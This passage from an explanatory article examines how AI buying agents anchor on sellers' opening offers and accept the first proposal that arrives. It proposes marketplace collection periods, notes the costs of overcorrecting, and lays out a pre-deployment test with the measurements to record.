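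The study doesn't measure susceptibility to an opening offer either. The seller always posted the first price, and the researchers didn't vary that price while keeping the item and counterpart the same. A trained buyer could, for example, capture twice as much surplus but still pay 40 cents more for each extra dollar in the seller's opening price, and the study wouldn't detect it.

### Collecting proposals before showing them

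A marketplace could collect proposals for a fixed time and then deliver them together, in random order. Until then, the buyer's agent would have no proposal to pay for. This rule addresses first-proposal acceptance, but it wouldn't stop a single seller from raising the price in a later negotiation by opening with a high offer.

In the office-chair example, proposals for $95, $84 and $90 arrived after two, five and nine seconds. A ten-second collection period would let the agent compare all three, but would delay the purchase by eight seconds compared with accepting the first. A six-second period would delay it by four seconds and still include the cheapest. If contractors took a day to prepare quotes, the same rule would delay hiring by a day. The marketplace could limit the delay by ending the period as soon as every seller the agent had contacted had replied.

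Shuffling the proposals is meant for models that favour a particular position in a list, such as Qwen3-4B. It would keep any seller from regularly benefiting from that bias, but it wouldn't make the model choose better, because a model that always picks the last proposal would then be picking one at random.

Bansal and colleagues didn't test this rule, so its effect on the agents that took first proposals is unknown. Their test of list order is somewhat encouraging, because the larger models favoured no position. But random choice would give the same pattern, so the test doesn't show that these models would pick the cheapest of three different proposals.

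A fixed collection period would also remove the advantage of replying sooner within the period, so sellers could use the time to prepare a better proposal. A deployer who can't change the marketplace could get the same benefit for one buyer by having the agent's own software hold proposals back from the model until the period ends.

### When a correction goes too far

An agent can give opening offers too little weight. Suppose half of the sellers have worn chairs and open at $100, while the other half have nearly new chairs, worth $30 more, and open at $130. A buyer that ignores the opening offer will bid too little for the nearly new chairs and lose many of them. An anchoring index of 0 is the right goal only if the buyer already knows everything it could learn from the opening offer.

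An agent that holds firm also loses some deals, and how much that matters depends on the principal's alternatives. Somebody who can buy the chair in a shop for $110 loses only the saving. A factory waiting for a spare part could lose far more than any discount would save, so its mandate should allow larger concessions as a deadline approaches.

An agent that collects too many proposals wastes time and money. Take the earlier example with prices from $8 to $12, and suppose each proposal costs the principal c dollars in delay and computing. If the agent decides in advance to collect n proposals, the expected total cost is

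8 + 4 ÷ (n + 1) + c × n

The total is lowest with five proposals if each costs 10 cents and with two if each costs 50 cents, so the instruction to compare three is only a reasonable default. Longer searches are also risky with current agents, since welfare fell in Magentic Marketplace when agents received more search results.

### A test before deployment

A deployer can measure both effects with the agent's real model, prompt and software. To measure anchoring, the deployer can have the agent buy the same chair many times from a scripted seller who opens at $100 in half the runs and $120 in the other half. The description of the chair should be complete, so that the agent can't learn anything more about it from the higher price.

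After the opening, the script should use the same list of prices in both versions, such as $98, $96 and $94. If the seller instead came down $2 at a time from each opening, its price would always be $20 higher in the version that opens at $120, and the agent would pay more even if it ignored the opening. But with a shared list, the drop from $120 to $98 may look generous and make the agent more willing to accept. Measuring the agent's first counteroffer avoids this problem, since it comes before any concession.

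If prices vary between runs with a standard deviation of $10, about 100 runs with each opening offer give an 80% chance of detecting a $4 difference in the average price. About 25 runs with each are enough for a difference of $8.

In the test for first-proposal acceptance, three sellers offer identical chairs for $84, $90 and $95, a few seconds apart. The test uses all six orders of arrival equally often. An agent that always takes the first proposal will pay $89.67 on average, $5.67 more than necessary. An agent that compares all three will always pay $84, and its purchases will be split evenly among the first, second and third proposals to arrive.

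| Test | Quantity to record | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Two openings | Change in the first counteroffer ÷ change in the opening | The opening's pull before the seller concedes anything |
| Two openings | Change in the agreed price ÷ change in the opening | The anchoring index |
| Two openings | Share of runs without a deal after each opening | How often the agent walks away |
| Two openings | Average gain, with failed runs counted as zero | The result for the principal |
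| Shuffled arrival | Share of purchases won by each arrival position | First-proposal acceptance |
| Shuffled arrival | Price paid minus the lowest price offered | What first-proposal acceptance costs |
| Shuffled arrival | Proposals read before payment | Whether the agent compared offers or never saw them |
| Shuffled arrival | Time from the first proposal to payment | The delay caused by comparing |

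The deployer should then repeat the second test with all three proposals in a single message. If the agent now pays $84, it can compare proposals but doesn't wait for them, and a collection period should help. If it still often pays $90 or $95, it compares them poorly, and making it wait won't be enough.
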